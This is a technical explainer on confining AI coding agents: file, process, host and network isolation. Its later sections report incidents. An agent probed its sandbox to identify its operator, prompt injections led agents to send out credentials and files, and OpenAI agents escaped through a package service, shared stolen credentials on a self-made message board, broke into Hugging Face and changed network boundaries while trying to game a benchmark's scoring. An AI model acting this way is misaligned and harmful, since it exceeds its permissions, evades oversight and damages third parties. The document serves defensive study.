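Landlock is a Linux mechanism that lets a process give up some of its user's access, without needing an administrator. In the repair job, the harness would start a small launcher program outside W, and the launcher would restrict itself before starting the agent's shell. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation, sets out the procedure:

1. The launcher lists the kinds of access it wants to restrict, such as reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files. The kernel will refuse every kind on the list unless a rule allows it.
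2. It adds a rule for each permitted folder. To do this it opens the folder and gives the kernel that open folder, together with the kinds of access to allow beneath it. One rule gives `/work/project` every kind on the list. Another gives `/usr`, where Linux keeps most programs and libraries, permission to read and execute only.
3. It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, so that it cannot gain extra privileges by starting a program that normally runs as the administrator.
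4. It applies the set of rules to itself. From then on, the kernel enforces them on the launcher and on every process it starts. No process can remove them, though it can add stricter ones.
5. It starts the shell.

When a process then asks for access *a* to a file *f*, the kernel's decision amounts to

```
allowed(f, a) = the user's ordinary permissions allow a on f
                AND, for every set of rules in force,
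                at least one rule on f or a folder above it allows a
```

A new set of rules can only reduce access, because an action must be allowed by every set. Within one set, though, each rule adds permissions, so if one rule makes the project folder writable, another can't make a subfolder read-only. Salaün therefore recommends attaching permissions as far down the folder tree as possible.

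With the two rules above, the repair job's accesses turn out as follows.

| Attempted access | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test runner loads a library from `/usr/lib` | Succeeds | R allows reading |
| The agent edits a source file in the project | Succeeds | W allows writing |
| A test reads the private key in `~/.ssh` | Fails | No rule covers the home folder |
| A program follows a link in the project to that key | Fails | The kernel checks the file that the link leads to |
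| An installation script changes `~/.bashrc`, which the shell runs at startup | Fails | No rule covers the home folder |
| A cleanup command deletes `build/` and `~/` | Deletes only `build/` | The kernel checks each deletion |
| The test runner writes to `/tmp` or `/dev/null` | Fails | The operator has not yet added these paths |
| The agent deletes the whole source tree | Succeeds | All of it lies in W |
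| A test reads a password file kept in the project | Succeeds | It lies in W |

Landlock also prevents a process from gaining access to a file by moving it. If a process tries to move or link a read-only file into a writable folder, the kernel blocks the operation because the process would have more access to the file in its new location.

Landlock enforces both file conditions for the contents of files but not for all of their metadata. It does not yet restrict the system calls that look up a file's size and dates, or those that change its permissions, owner or timestamps. The repair agent could therefore learn that a private key exists and when it last changed, and could alter the permissions on the developer's files outside W. An operator can protect the remaining metadata by running the agent in a container that does not contain the developer's files, or under a user account that does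 not own them.

Files that a process opened before restricting itself are another exception. The launcher has to close anything it inherited from the harness, such as a settings file, before it starts the shell.

Older kernels support fewer Landlock restrictions. Before the third version of its interface, for example, Landlock could not stop a process from truncating a file, which can erase the contents without Landlock's write permission. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel offers, and the sample code continues even if the kernel has no Landlock. This suits an application protecting itself against its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. But when an agent's operator is relying on W, the launcher should refuse to start the shell if the kernel lacks even one restriction that the boundary needs.

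### What coding agents allow by default

Claude Code and Codex both use the operating system to confine the commands they run. On macOS they use a built-in framework called Seatbelt, and on Linux a tool called bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces. According to Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the main defaults are these:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
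|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, including temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
| What stays read-only within those folders? | Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |
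| What can sandboxed commands read? | The whole computer, except folders on a deny list | Almost anything the user can read |
| Does the sandbox cover the harness's own file tools? | No, they follow separate permission rules | Yes |

Codex recommends starting in read-only mode when a folder is not under version control, because the user may have no earlier copy to restore. When Claude Code's sandbox is off, its limits on shell commands depend on the harness's permission checks of each command's text. Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff, lists assuming that the sandbox restricts everything as the most common mistake. For example, a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file does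 not stop Claude Code's own Read tool from reading it.

Both products keep certain files read-only because a write inside W can later have an effect outside it. A Git hook is a small program that Git runs automatically, such as before a commit. If the agent could edit a hook, the developer might later run it outside the sandbox by using Git. The agent's write would satisfy writes(P) ⊆ W, but a process outside P would then cause the harm. Protecting hooks and settings prevents the least visible cases but not all of them, because the agent's job is to change code that somebody will eventually run. A person still has to review the change before running it outside the sandbox.

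The limits on reading are much looser than those on writing, largely because development tools keep libraries and settings in many places and fail in confusing ways when they cannot read them. Wiesen describes how OpenAI's newer Windows sandbox runs commands under a separate user account, which by default cannot read the developer's personal folder. OpenAI wanted the agent to read whatever the developer could, so its setup program grants the new account read access to that folder and several others.

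Broad read access is less dangerous when commands have no network access, as in Codex's default mode, because a program that reads a key cannot easily send it anywhere. But anything a command prints goes back to the model, and usually into the transcript, so a secret can still leave the sandbox. The user may also turn on network access later without reconsidering what the agent can read.

Both products let users narrow the set of readable files. In Claude Code, a user can block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and then allow the project again, or use a single setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can start with only the system paths that common tools need and add the project as a writable folder, which comes close to the repair job's W and R. A profile can also deny access to files inside the project,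 such as every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords.

Letting an agent read only a small set of files is safer than letting it read the whole disk except for listed secrets. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files for Claude Code, so the user has to think of each one. Deny patterns can also miss files. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for files that match some of its deny patterns before the sandbox starts, so it may miss a matching file that appears during the run.

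### What OpenClaw learned from inside a sandbox

An agent can learn a lot from even a small set of readable files. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues also studied. AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and prompted it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first, the agent could access the outside network only through internal proxies that connected it to language models.

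The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in TLS certificates, the files servers use to prove their identity. The container's DNS settings, which tell programs where to look up internet addresses, contained a username from which the agent inferred an employee's full name. Hardware identifiers and version strings revealed the cloud provider. The agent's own configuration files showed how AISI routed and authenticated its requests to language models.

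One request to the model service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes). The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It was permitted to use the service, so file restrictions alone could not have prevented this discovery.

AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent connected directly to external services and found AISI's domain name in their certificates.

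AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment measures what an agent can find when it tries and doesn't measure how often agents look without being asked. It also involved only one agent on one platform. But the information came from ordinary parts of a working system, and other test environments are likely to contain similar traces.

An operator who lists the readable set therefore has to include configuration files, certificates and metadata, as well as documents and source code. Many of these must stay readable because programs need them. For example, programs use DNS settings to find other machines and certificates to verify the identity of the machines they connect to. The operator has to change what these files contain instead, for example by giving the container a generic username and neutral domain names. The model service can likewise show the agent only the models it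 needs.

Removing identifying details protects the operator's confidentiality, but it may do less to hide that the agent is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently. AISI warns that an unusually empty environment can be a sign of a test.

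## Confining subprocesses and protecting the host

Landlock's file rules work for the repair job because the kernel applies them to every process that the agent's shell starts. The limits on time, memory and the number of processes also need to apply to all of these processes, and so does whatever isolates them from the rest of the host.

### What one test command starts

Suppose the operator lets the agent run `make test` without asking. `make` is a standard tool that reads build steps from a file in the project and carries them out. In this project it starts the following processes:

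```
shell
└── make test              the approved command
    ├── build.sh           a script in the project
    │   ├── codegen        a program from a package downloaded earlier
    │   └── cache-server   a background job to speed up later builds
    └── test runner
        └── the project's tests
```

The harness handles one tool call, passing `make test` to the shell and getting back some text and an exit code of 0, which means success. That command also runs `codegen`, whose code nobody has read, and starts `cache-server`, which the build script never stops. `cache-server` keeps running after the tool call ends, with all the access it had at the start. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, cites case studies in which agents left background processes running in much the same way.

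A rule that checks only the tool call would approve `make test` without checking the processes it starts. Those processes can't be predicted from the call, because what `build.sh` starts depends on files the agent may have just edited. NVIDIA advises operators to sandbox everything the agent's software starts, including hooks, start-up scripts and skills as well as tool calls.

### Limits that every descendant inherits

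On Linux, a process usually starts another program in two steps. The system call `fork` makes a copy of the process, and `exec` then replaces the program running in the copy. A limit survives both steps only if the kernel attaches it to the process, copies it at the fork and keeps it at the exec. If L(p) is the set of effects that the kernel allows process p, the sandbox needs two properties:

```
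if p starts q,                          then L(q)  ⊆ L(p)
if a sandboxed process changes L(p)
to L′(p),                               then L′(p) ⊆ L(p)
```

A child process never gets more access than its parent, and processes in the sandbox can tighten limits but not loosen them. `codegen`, `cache-server` and anything they start therefore stay within the limits of the original shell.

This strictness is a problem when a subprocess needs access that the agent shouldn't have. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines how to let a coding agent compile research software without reading one part of the source code. In one of the systems it considers, subprocesses inherit the agent's restrictions, so a compiler started by the agent can't read that part either. An operator using that system has to run the compiler as a separate service outside the agent's process tree, with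 its own limits.

The right limits can also change during a run. Installing a package requires the network, but the tests that follow usually don't, as Wang and Zheng point out in *Sandlock* (2026). Their sandbox lets the harness detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access from then on. This only tightens the limits, so it respects both properties. They caution that a program can change its name, so the name is useful for detecting the test runner but unreliable as a security barrier.

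*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) goes much further and forbids the agent's process tree from starting any other program. Even reads and writes in the agent's own workspace go through a broker, a separate process that checks and records each one. This gives the operator tight control, but the repair agent could not run `make test` in such a sandbox.

A process passes its limits only to its descendants. If the agent can ask a program outside the sandbox to start something, the new process inherits that program's limits instead. This commonly happens with the service that starts Docker containers. A container that the agent requests from the host's service is a child of that service, so none of the shell's limits apply to it. To avoid this, the product described in Docker's *Isolation layers* gives each sandbox its own container service. However, the local servers that supply an agent with extra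 tools still run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's service.

### What Linux provides

Linux has no single "sandbox" switch. Operators combine several mechanisms, each of which restricts something different.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. In a separate process namespace, `codegen` can list and signal the other programs in the sandbox, but not the developer's editor or browser. A mount namespace gives `codegen` a different tree of files, and a new network namespace has no outside connection until somebody adds one. Child processes start in their parent's namespaces. But namespaces don't limit how much memory or processor time the programs use, and they leave some of the host's details visible, such as its processor model.

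A user namespace lets a process act as the administrator ("root") inside the sandbox while the kernel treats it as an ordinary user outside. This is convenient, but it also gives the process access to parts of the kernel that ordinary users normally can't reach, and any of them may contain a flaw. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that adding user namespaces to containers may make them less safe.

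A control group limits the total resources, such as memory, that a set of processes can use. Per-process limits inherited from a parent don't cap the total, because 200 processes limited to 1 GB of memory each could still use 200 GB together. A new process automatically joins its parent's control group, so its usage counts toward the group's limits. When the group reaches its maximum number of processes, the kernel blocks new ones, which stops a fork bomb from growing. An administrator can change these limits by editing files, so the sandbox must prevent its own processes from writing to those files.

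Somebody also has to choose the resource limits. A sample configuration in AISI's documentation gives a container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products with their default settings and found that only one capped the number of processes, at 76,946. A cap that high would do little to protect a developer's laptop.

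Sandlock does not use control groups, because setting them up often requires administrator rights. Instead, a supervisor outside the sandbox counts the system calls that start processes and rejects any beyond the limit. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy programs, but they recommend control groups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

System-call filters, which Linux calls seccomp, reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach. The kernel runs the filter at every system call and refuses any call the filter doesn't permit. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process can add filters but can't remove them. Docker's default filter is fairly permissive, blocking about 44 of more than 300 calls. That figure dates from 2017, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked it again in May 2026.

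A filter checks the system call's number and the raw values that the program passes with it. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter can't read what is stored there. The filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but forbidding one particular file requires a file rule or a mount namespace.

The ban on gaining privileges comes from the `no_new_privs` flag, which the launcher set before it applied Landlock. With the flag set, even `sudo` gets only the rights of the process that started it. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can turn it off.

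The flag does not remove privileges that a program already has. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that was told to give a social media post a particular update time, although the interface had no function for setting it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser was running as root, and used the browser's privileges to become root itself and change the time. Setting the flag on the agent's shell would not have taken root away from the browser. The operator has to start every program in the sandbox with only the privileges it needs.

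*Permission Denied* (2026) combines several such restrictions to measure how well coding agents work under them. The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't regain administrator rights. The file system is read-only outside a small workspace, and network traffic goes through a proxy the agent can't reconfigure. Every child process inherits these restrictions. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it learns of each one only when an operation fails.

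### Stopping everything when time runs out

The repair job's time limit covers every process in the run. If the harness kills only the shell after 30 minutes, `cache-server` keeps running, because Linux doesn't kill a process's children when the process exits.

Killing the whole process group is better. A process group is a set of processes, normally everything one command started, that the operating system can signal together. But a process can move to a new group, and programs designed to run in the background routinely do. Following the links from parent to child can fail too. When `build.sh` exits, Linux gives `cache-server` a new parent, which breaks the link to `make test`.

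The control group is more dependable, since `cache-server` stays in it whatever happens to its parent or its process group. Recent versions of Linux can kill everything in a control group with one request, including processes that start during the kill. Process namespaces are another option, because the kernel kills all the other processes in a namespace when its first process ends. With any of these methods, the timer should run outside the sandbox, as Su and Wen's watchdog does, because a program inside might stop a timer that ran alongside it.

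Many harnesses put a time limit on each command, but that doesn't limit the run as a whole. A time limit can also cause a command to run more than once. By default, AISI's Inspect allows a sandbox to retry a command that timed out, up to twice, in case the container service was at fault. If the first attempt had already started a background job, a retry might start a second one. Developers can turn retries off for commands that are unsafe to repeat.

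What remains after a run depends on the product. Inspect deletes its containers when a task finishes, but if somebody interrupts the clean-up, the containers may remain until the operator removes them with a separate command. In Docker's sandboxes, files inside the virtual machine persist until the user deletes the sandbox, so a program that the agent had set to run at start-up could run again after a restart.

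### What stands between the agent and the host

Namespaces, control groups and filters all rely on the host's kernel to enforce them, so a program in a container that exploits a kernel flaw may take over the whole machine. The software that sets up containers can also have flaws. Rashidi describes how a flaw in runc, a widely used container program, let a specially made container reach the host's files. That flaw has since been patched. Sandlock and the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex on Linux also share the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock addresses.

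gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that carries out Linux system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to compromise gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices, designed to start quickly. The processor's virtualisation features separate the microVM's kernel from the host, so an agent that becomes root, or even takes over that kernel, would still have to exploit the hypervisor or the simulated disks and network cards to control the host.

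Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, compared these designs in a talk on 1 July 2026, which the technology news site The Stack reported. He preferred microVMs because they make an escape much harder, though not impossible. Docker also relies on microVMs and lets agents use administrator rights inside them, which would be far riskier in a container. AISI warns against relying on an ordinary user account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may become root in its container.

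Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements allow a rough comparison. They ran a trivial command and a data-analysis script 100 times each in every product on a single server, and counted how many different system calls the sandboxing software made to the host's kernel. They also looked for 28 details of the host, such as its memory size and disk serial numbers, from inside each sandbox.

| Product | Type | Different system calls reaching the host (trivial command / script) | System calls its filter allows | Host details visible inside |
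|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 57 / 62 | No filter | 10 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 / 41 | 84 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 / 25 | No filter | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 / 13 | 55 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 5 / 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 1 |

The ranking in the third column matches what the designs suggest, but the container result is a weak basis for judging containers in general. Daytona was the only container system tested, and it starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter, which an operator can't restore without changing Daytona's source code. A well-configured container would probably have done better.

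The counts also come from harmless programs. If an attacker took control of the sandboxing software, its filter would limit what the attacker could try next, but microsandbox has no filter. A low count does not show that the remaining code is free of flaws. microsandbox's engine has no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat this as missing evidence because they found no regular automated testing or academic study of the engine.

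The developers of the underlying engines generally had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but products that use those engines could be much slower to adopt it. For customers who host E2B themselves, the default version of Firecracker, a microVM engine, had not changed for 399 days. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but leaves the operator to keep Docker and the host up to date with security fixes.

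AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) reports that advanced models could break out of some containers and that larger models did better. Teams therefore need to reassess container isolation as models improve.

### What stronger isolation costs

Agents often run many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute, so a sandbox's start-up time can add up. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker, which runs without administrator rights. They built Sandlock, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their Firecracker figure may be low, since *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every job its own microVM, puts it in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

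If the repair agent ran 30 commands a minute for half an hour, starting a new Docker container for each command would add about four and a half minutes in total. Starting a new Firecracker microVM for each would add about a minute and a half, based on Wang and Zheng's figure, and Sandlock would add about five seconds. Starting one sandbox for the whole job makes the difference negligible, but anything one command leaves behind can then affect the next.

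gVisor also slows programs down while they run. *Caging the Agents* reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% more overhead when reading files sequentially. That hardly matters to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, which takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. It may matter more in the repair job, where builds and tests read large numbers of files.

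Speed is a weak reason to choose a container over a microVM for a job lasting half an hour. Compatibility can be a better one, because microVMs need hardware virtualisation, which isn't available on every rented server. Some build tools also depend on details of Linux that gVisor reproduces imperfectly.

Even a microVM can't protect the host if the agent edits shared project files that the developer later runs outside the VM. Docker offers an alternative in which the agent edits a private copy of the project, and the original folder stays unchanged until the developer chooses which changes to bring back.

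### Choosing a level of isolation

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has, including whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the machine the sandbox runs on. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact.

It makes sense for a team to start by choosing the model's tools, because that choice affects how much host and network isolation the team needs. A model that answers questions with only a calculator can't start a program, so a virtual machine would add little protection. Once the model has a shell, removing other tools achieves much less because the model can write replacements. The team then has to rely mainly on host and network isolation.

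To protect the host, the team should consider what else is on the machine, who wrote the code that will run there, and how good the model is at finding flaws. If the repair agent is working on the developer's own project, a well-configured container may be enough. If the project comes from a stranger, or the developer's laptop also holds valuable credentials, a microVM is safer. An agent being tested for hacking skills should run in a virtual machine on a computer that holds nothing else of value. Network access needs a separate decision in each case, and the repair agent should still be able to reach only one package mirror.

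AISI's toolkit supports several levels of host isolation. It uses Docker for simple tests, Kubernetes (a system for managing many containers) for more complex environments, and virtual machines managed by Proxmox for high-risk ones. AISI expects the senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead to agree on the level case by case.

A high level on one axis doesn't make up for a low level on another. AISI's agents didn't break out of their virtual machines, for instance, but they still harmed outsiders through the open internet connection. OpenAI's agents got out through a package service they had permission to use. According to The Stack, OpenAI's disclosures did not suggest that the design of the sandboxes was at fault.

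OpenAI has since strengthened host and network isolation, and now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Bhardwaj's talk shows that OpenAI was already using microVMs before it disclosed the incident. The second network layer may be the more important change, because OpenAI no longer wants a workload's security to depend on any single sandbox, network control or supporting service.

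## Confining network access and indirect routes to the internet

The remaining condition in the repair job's boundary is net(P) ⊆ N, where N contains only downloading packages from the mirror. Network engineers are used to blocking every other connection. It is harder to work out what an agent can make the mirror do on its behalf, and OpenAI's boundary failed at this point in July 2026.

### Refusing connections by default

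In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. It read like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so neither the model nor a filter had much basis for flagging it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the connection regardless of its purpose.

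The simplest control is to give the sandbox no network, which is how a new network namespace starts. To permit a destination, an operator adds a single route to an external checkpoint that blocks any destination not on its allowlist. As with readable files, an allowlist is safer than a blocklist because a forgotten entry causes a failed build rather than unnoticed access to a forbidden destination.

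Checkpoints differ in how much of a request they can inspect. When the repair agent installs a package, its program first gets the mirror's numerical address from a name server, then connects to that address, and finally sends a request, usually encrypted, for the file.

| Control | What it can check | Enforcement point | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | The numerical address of each connection | The host's kernel, the hypervisor or a network gateway | Which site the program wants, if several share an address, and what it does there |
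| Filtering proxy | The name of the site and, if the proxy decrypts the traffic, the operation | A separate program that relays the sandbox's traffic | Any traffic that does not pass through it |
| Restricted name server | The names that programs look up | The name server that the sandbox uses | Connections to an address the program already knows |
| Package mirror | The packages that programs request | The mirror's own software | Requests that its software handles wrongly |

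A filter that relies on monitoring name lookups is weak because a program controls its own lookups. Crosley (2026), in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, reports that the agents in that incident replaced the lookup function inside their own programs. He recommends checking the address of each connection at a point the agent cannot modify. Hugging Face had such a control in front of its production database, and it blocked the agents' attempts to connect.

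IP addresses alone are too coarse for most allowlists, because large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses. Operators therefore usually combine a firewall with a proxy. The firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the proxy, which allows only approved sites and operations.

### What a permitted site lets an agent do

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher that Claude Cowork's allowlist had a gap. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. The researcher placed a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in the user's workspace. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

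Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function the site offers. It fixed the gap with a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks a type of request that would make those servers fetch something from elsewhere.

Read-only access is also difficult to enforce. OpenAI gave some research workloads access to a web cache, a service that fetched internet pages under central rules. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May 2026 agents used the cache and access tokens that other people had accidentally published to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small relay there for further requests. In a separate episode, agents wrote thousands of messages on a public wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German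 Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that companies cannot treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary.

A proxy can block the types of web request that normally send data, but some sites also make changes when they receive a request that appears only to read data. For the repair job, the proxy should therefore allow only the form of request that downloads a package, instead of blocking a list of requests that might make changes.

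### Transitive reach

Even a perfect proxy only controls what the sandbox asks of the mirror. What the mirror then does depends on the mirror's software and its own network access. The relationship is easier to see as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A can make B act:

```
sandbox ──► mirror ──► internet
```

Let D(A) be everything A can make act directly. The transitive reach of A, written T(A), adds everything those services can make act in turn:

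```
T(A) = D(A) together with T(B) for every B in D(A)
```

The sandbox can connect directly only to the mirror, but it can reach the internet through the mirror. The condition net(P) ⊆ N still holds because it covers only direct connections.

T(A) is a worst case. The mirror needs the internet to fetch packages, but that doesn't mean the agent can direct it to any site it likes. The agent's real reach depends on what it can get the mirror to do:

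| What the agent can make the mirror do | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Return a package that it already stores | The mirror only |
| Fetch a named package from a public registry | The registry, for downloads |
| Send a request to an address the agent chooses | Most of the internet, through the mirror |
| Run the agent's own code | Everything the mirror's machine can reach, including internal systems |

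The operator can choose between the first two by configuring the mirror. The last two result from flaws, which the operator can't rule out by reading the configuration because nobody may have found them yet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) states that an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over".

GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were exposed to the public internet. For a package mirror, the operator should block functions that clients never need when installing packages, such as administrative ones, and limit the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. Limiting connections is the more robust measure because, if another machine enforces the limit, it still works after an agent has taken over the mirror's software.

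The mirror can still reach the registries, and some of them accept uploads as well as downloads. An operator can remove the mirror's outgoing connection altogether by filling the mirror in advance. This would suit the repair job if the project lists its packages, but the agent could not install a package that nobody had foreseen.

Like the mirror, a name server can give the sandbox an indirect route to the internet. If it doesn't have the address for a name, it queries other servers, eventually including one run by the name's owner. A lookup can therefore carry a little data out to that owner, and the answer can carry some back, even if the sandbox never opens a connection to the outside. The blog jcmunera discusses a case of this that the security company Check Point found in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI finished fixing it on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence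 that anybody had exploited it. If the repair job's sandbox needs only the mirror, its name server should resolve the mirror's name and refuse all others.

A shared service can also connect sandboxes to one another. If one agent can leave text on the mirror and an agent in another sandbox reads and follows it, the first agent can influence the second. Controls on outgoing internet traffic don't block this because the text never travels over the internet.

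### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's research platform gave each agent its own container and controlled the container's network separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others were allowed limited browsing or package installation. For packages, the platform used Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted internally as a mirror of the public registries. The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. They had no direct internet access, but they could contact the package service, which could contact the internet.

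Agents had begun to misuse the service two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential that OpenAI had issued for installing packages also let agents write files, so they needed no security flaw to do this. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them make the service send requests to addresses they chose, and they shared the method on the board.

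In early July, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential, and blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents got back on the internet through the rebuilt service, and later that day they restarted the message board by writing messages as folder names. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they could do this with the minimal permission needed to install packages, since the product isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. The repairs had closed particular routes, but agents could still reach the service, and the service could still reach the internet.

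On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, as designed. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting the package service.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had moved through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access, which would suggest poor separation between machines. The August technical report corrects this account and identifies the package service as the main way out, so better separation would not have been enough.

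### The systems the agents reached

Once outside, agents looked for material related to their tests and found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally exposed. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as what Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Willison, calls "an external launchpad for the agent". From there and elsewhere, between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, gained administrator rights on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

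With each system they took over, the graph grew. At its longest, one chain looked like this:

```
container ──► package service ──► application on Modal
          ──► Hugging Face servers ──► Hugging Face's internal network
```

OpenAI could not have listed the later links in any allowlist for the container, because the agents created them. The agents reached the last one by using a stolen key to enrol the Modal application in Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass the controls protecting its source code from outsiders.

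On 19 July, the agents also turned back to OpenAI's systems, where they took administrator control of a research cluster, obtained cloud credentials and created load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. The agents had previously found gaps in the network boundary, but now they were changing the boundary itself. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its platform to incoming traffic.

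### What the message board added

OpenAI had meant the test runs to be separate, so that one agent's discovery would help only that agent. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it posted them for the others.

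Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's servers but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares the pattern to a computer worm because a message takes over one agent, which then passes it to the next. He points out that email or shared documents could carry such messages instead of the package cache.

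Wijk and colleagues, who work for the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are estimates because they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

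### Tasks that no model had solved

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers name a weakness for each task, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. Hard tasks take longer, so the 93% may reflect both the tasks' difficulty and the extra time agents had to explore.

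The two investigations differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers within hours of starting the board, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's shorter account largely agrees, and adds that its version of the scoring program made no such check, so days of intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

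Removing or flagging the unsolved tasks would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented most of this activity, but the route would have stayed open. Models had previously solved some of the tasks on the board, and an agent can look for a shortcut on any task.

### OpenAI's network changes

On 20 July, OpenAI cut outgoing traffic from the research platform and blocked its access to the package service, which it later removed from the platform. It also deleted private links between the platform and the web cache and prevented anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers.

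In OpenAI's permanent design, technical controls now prohibit high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services so that none of them offers a less protected route to the internet.

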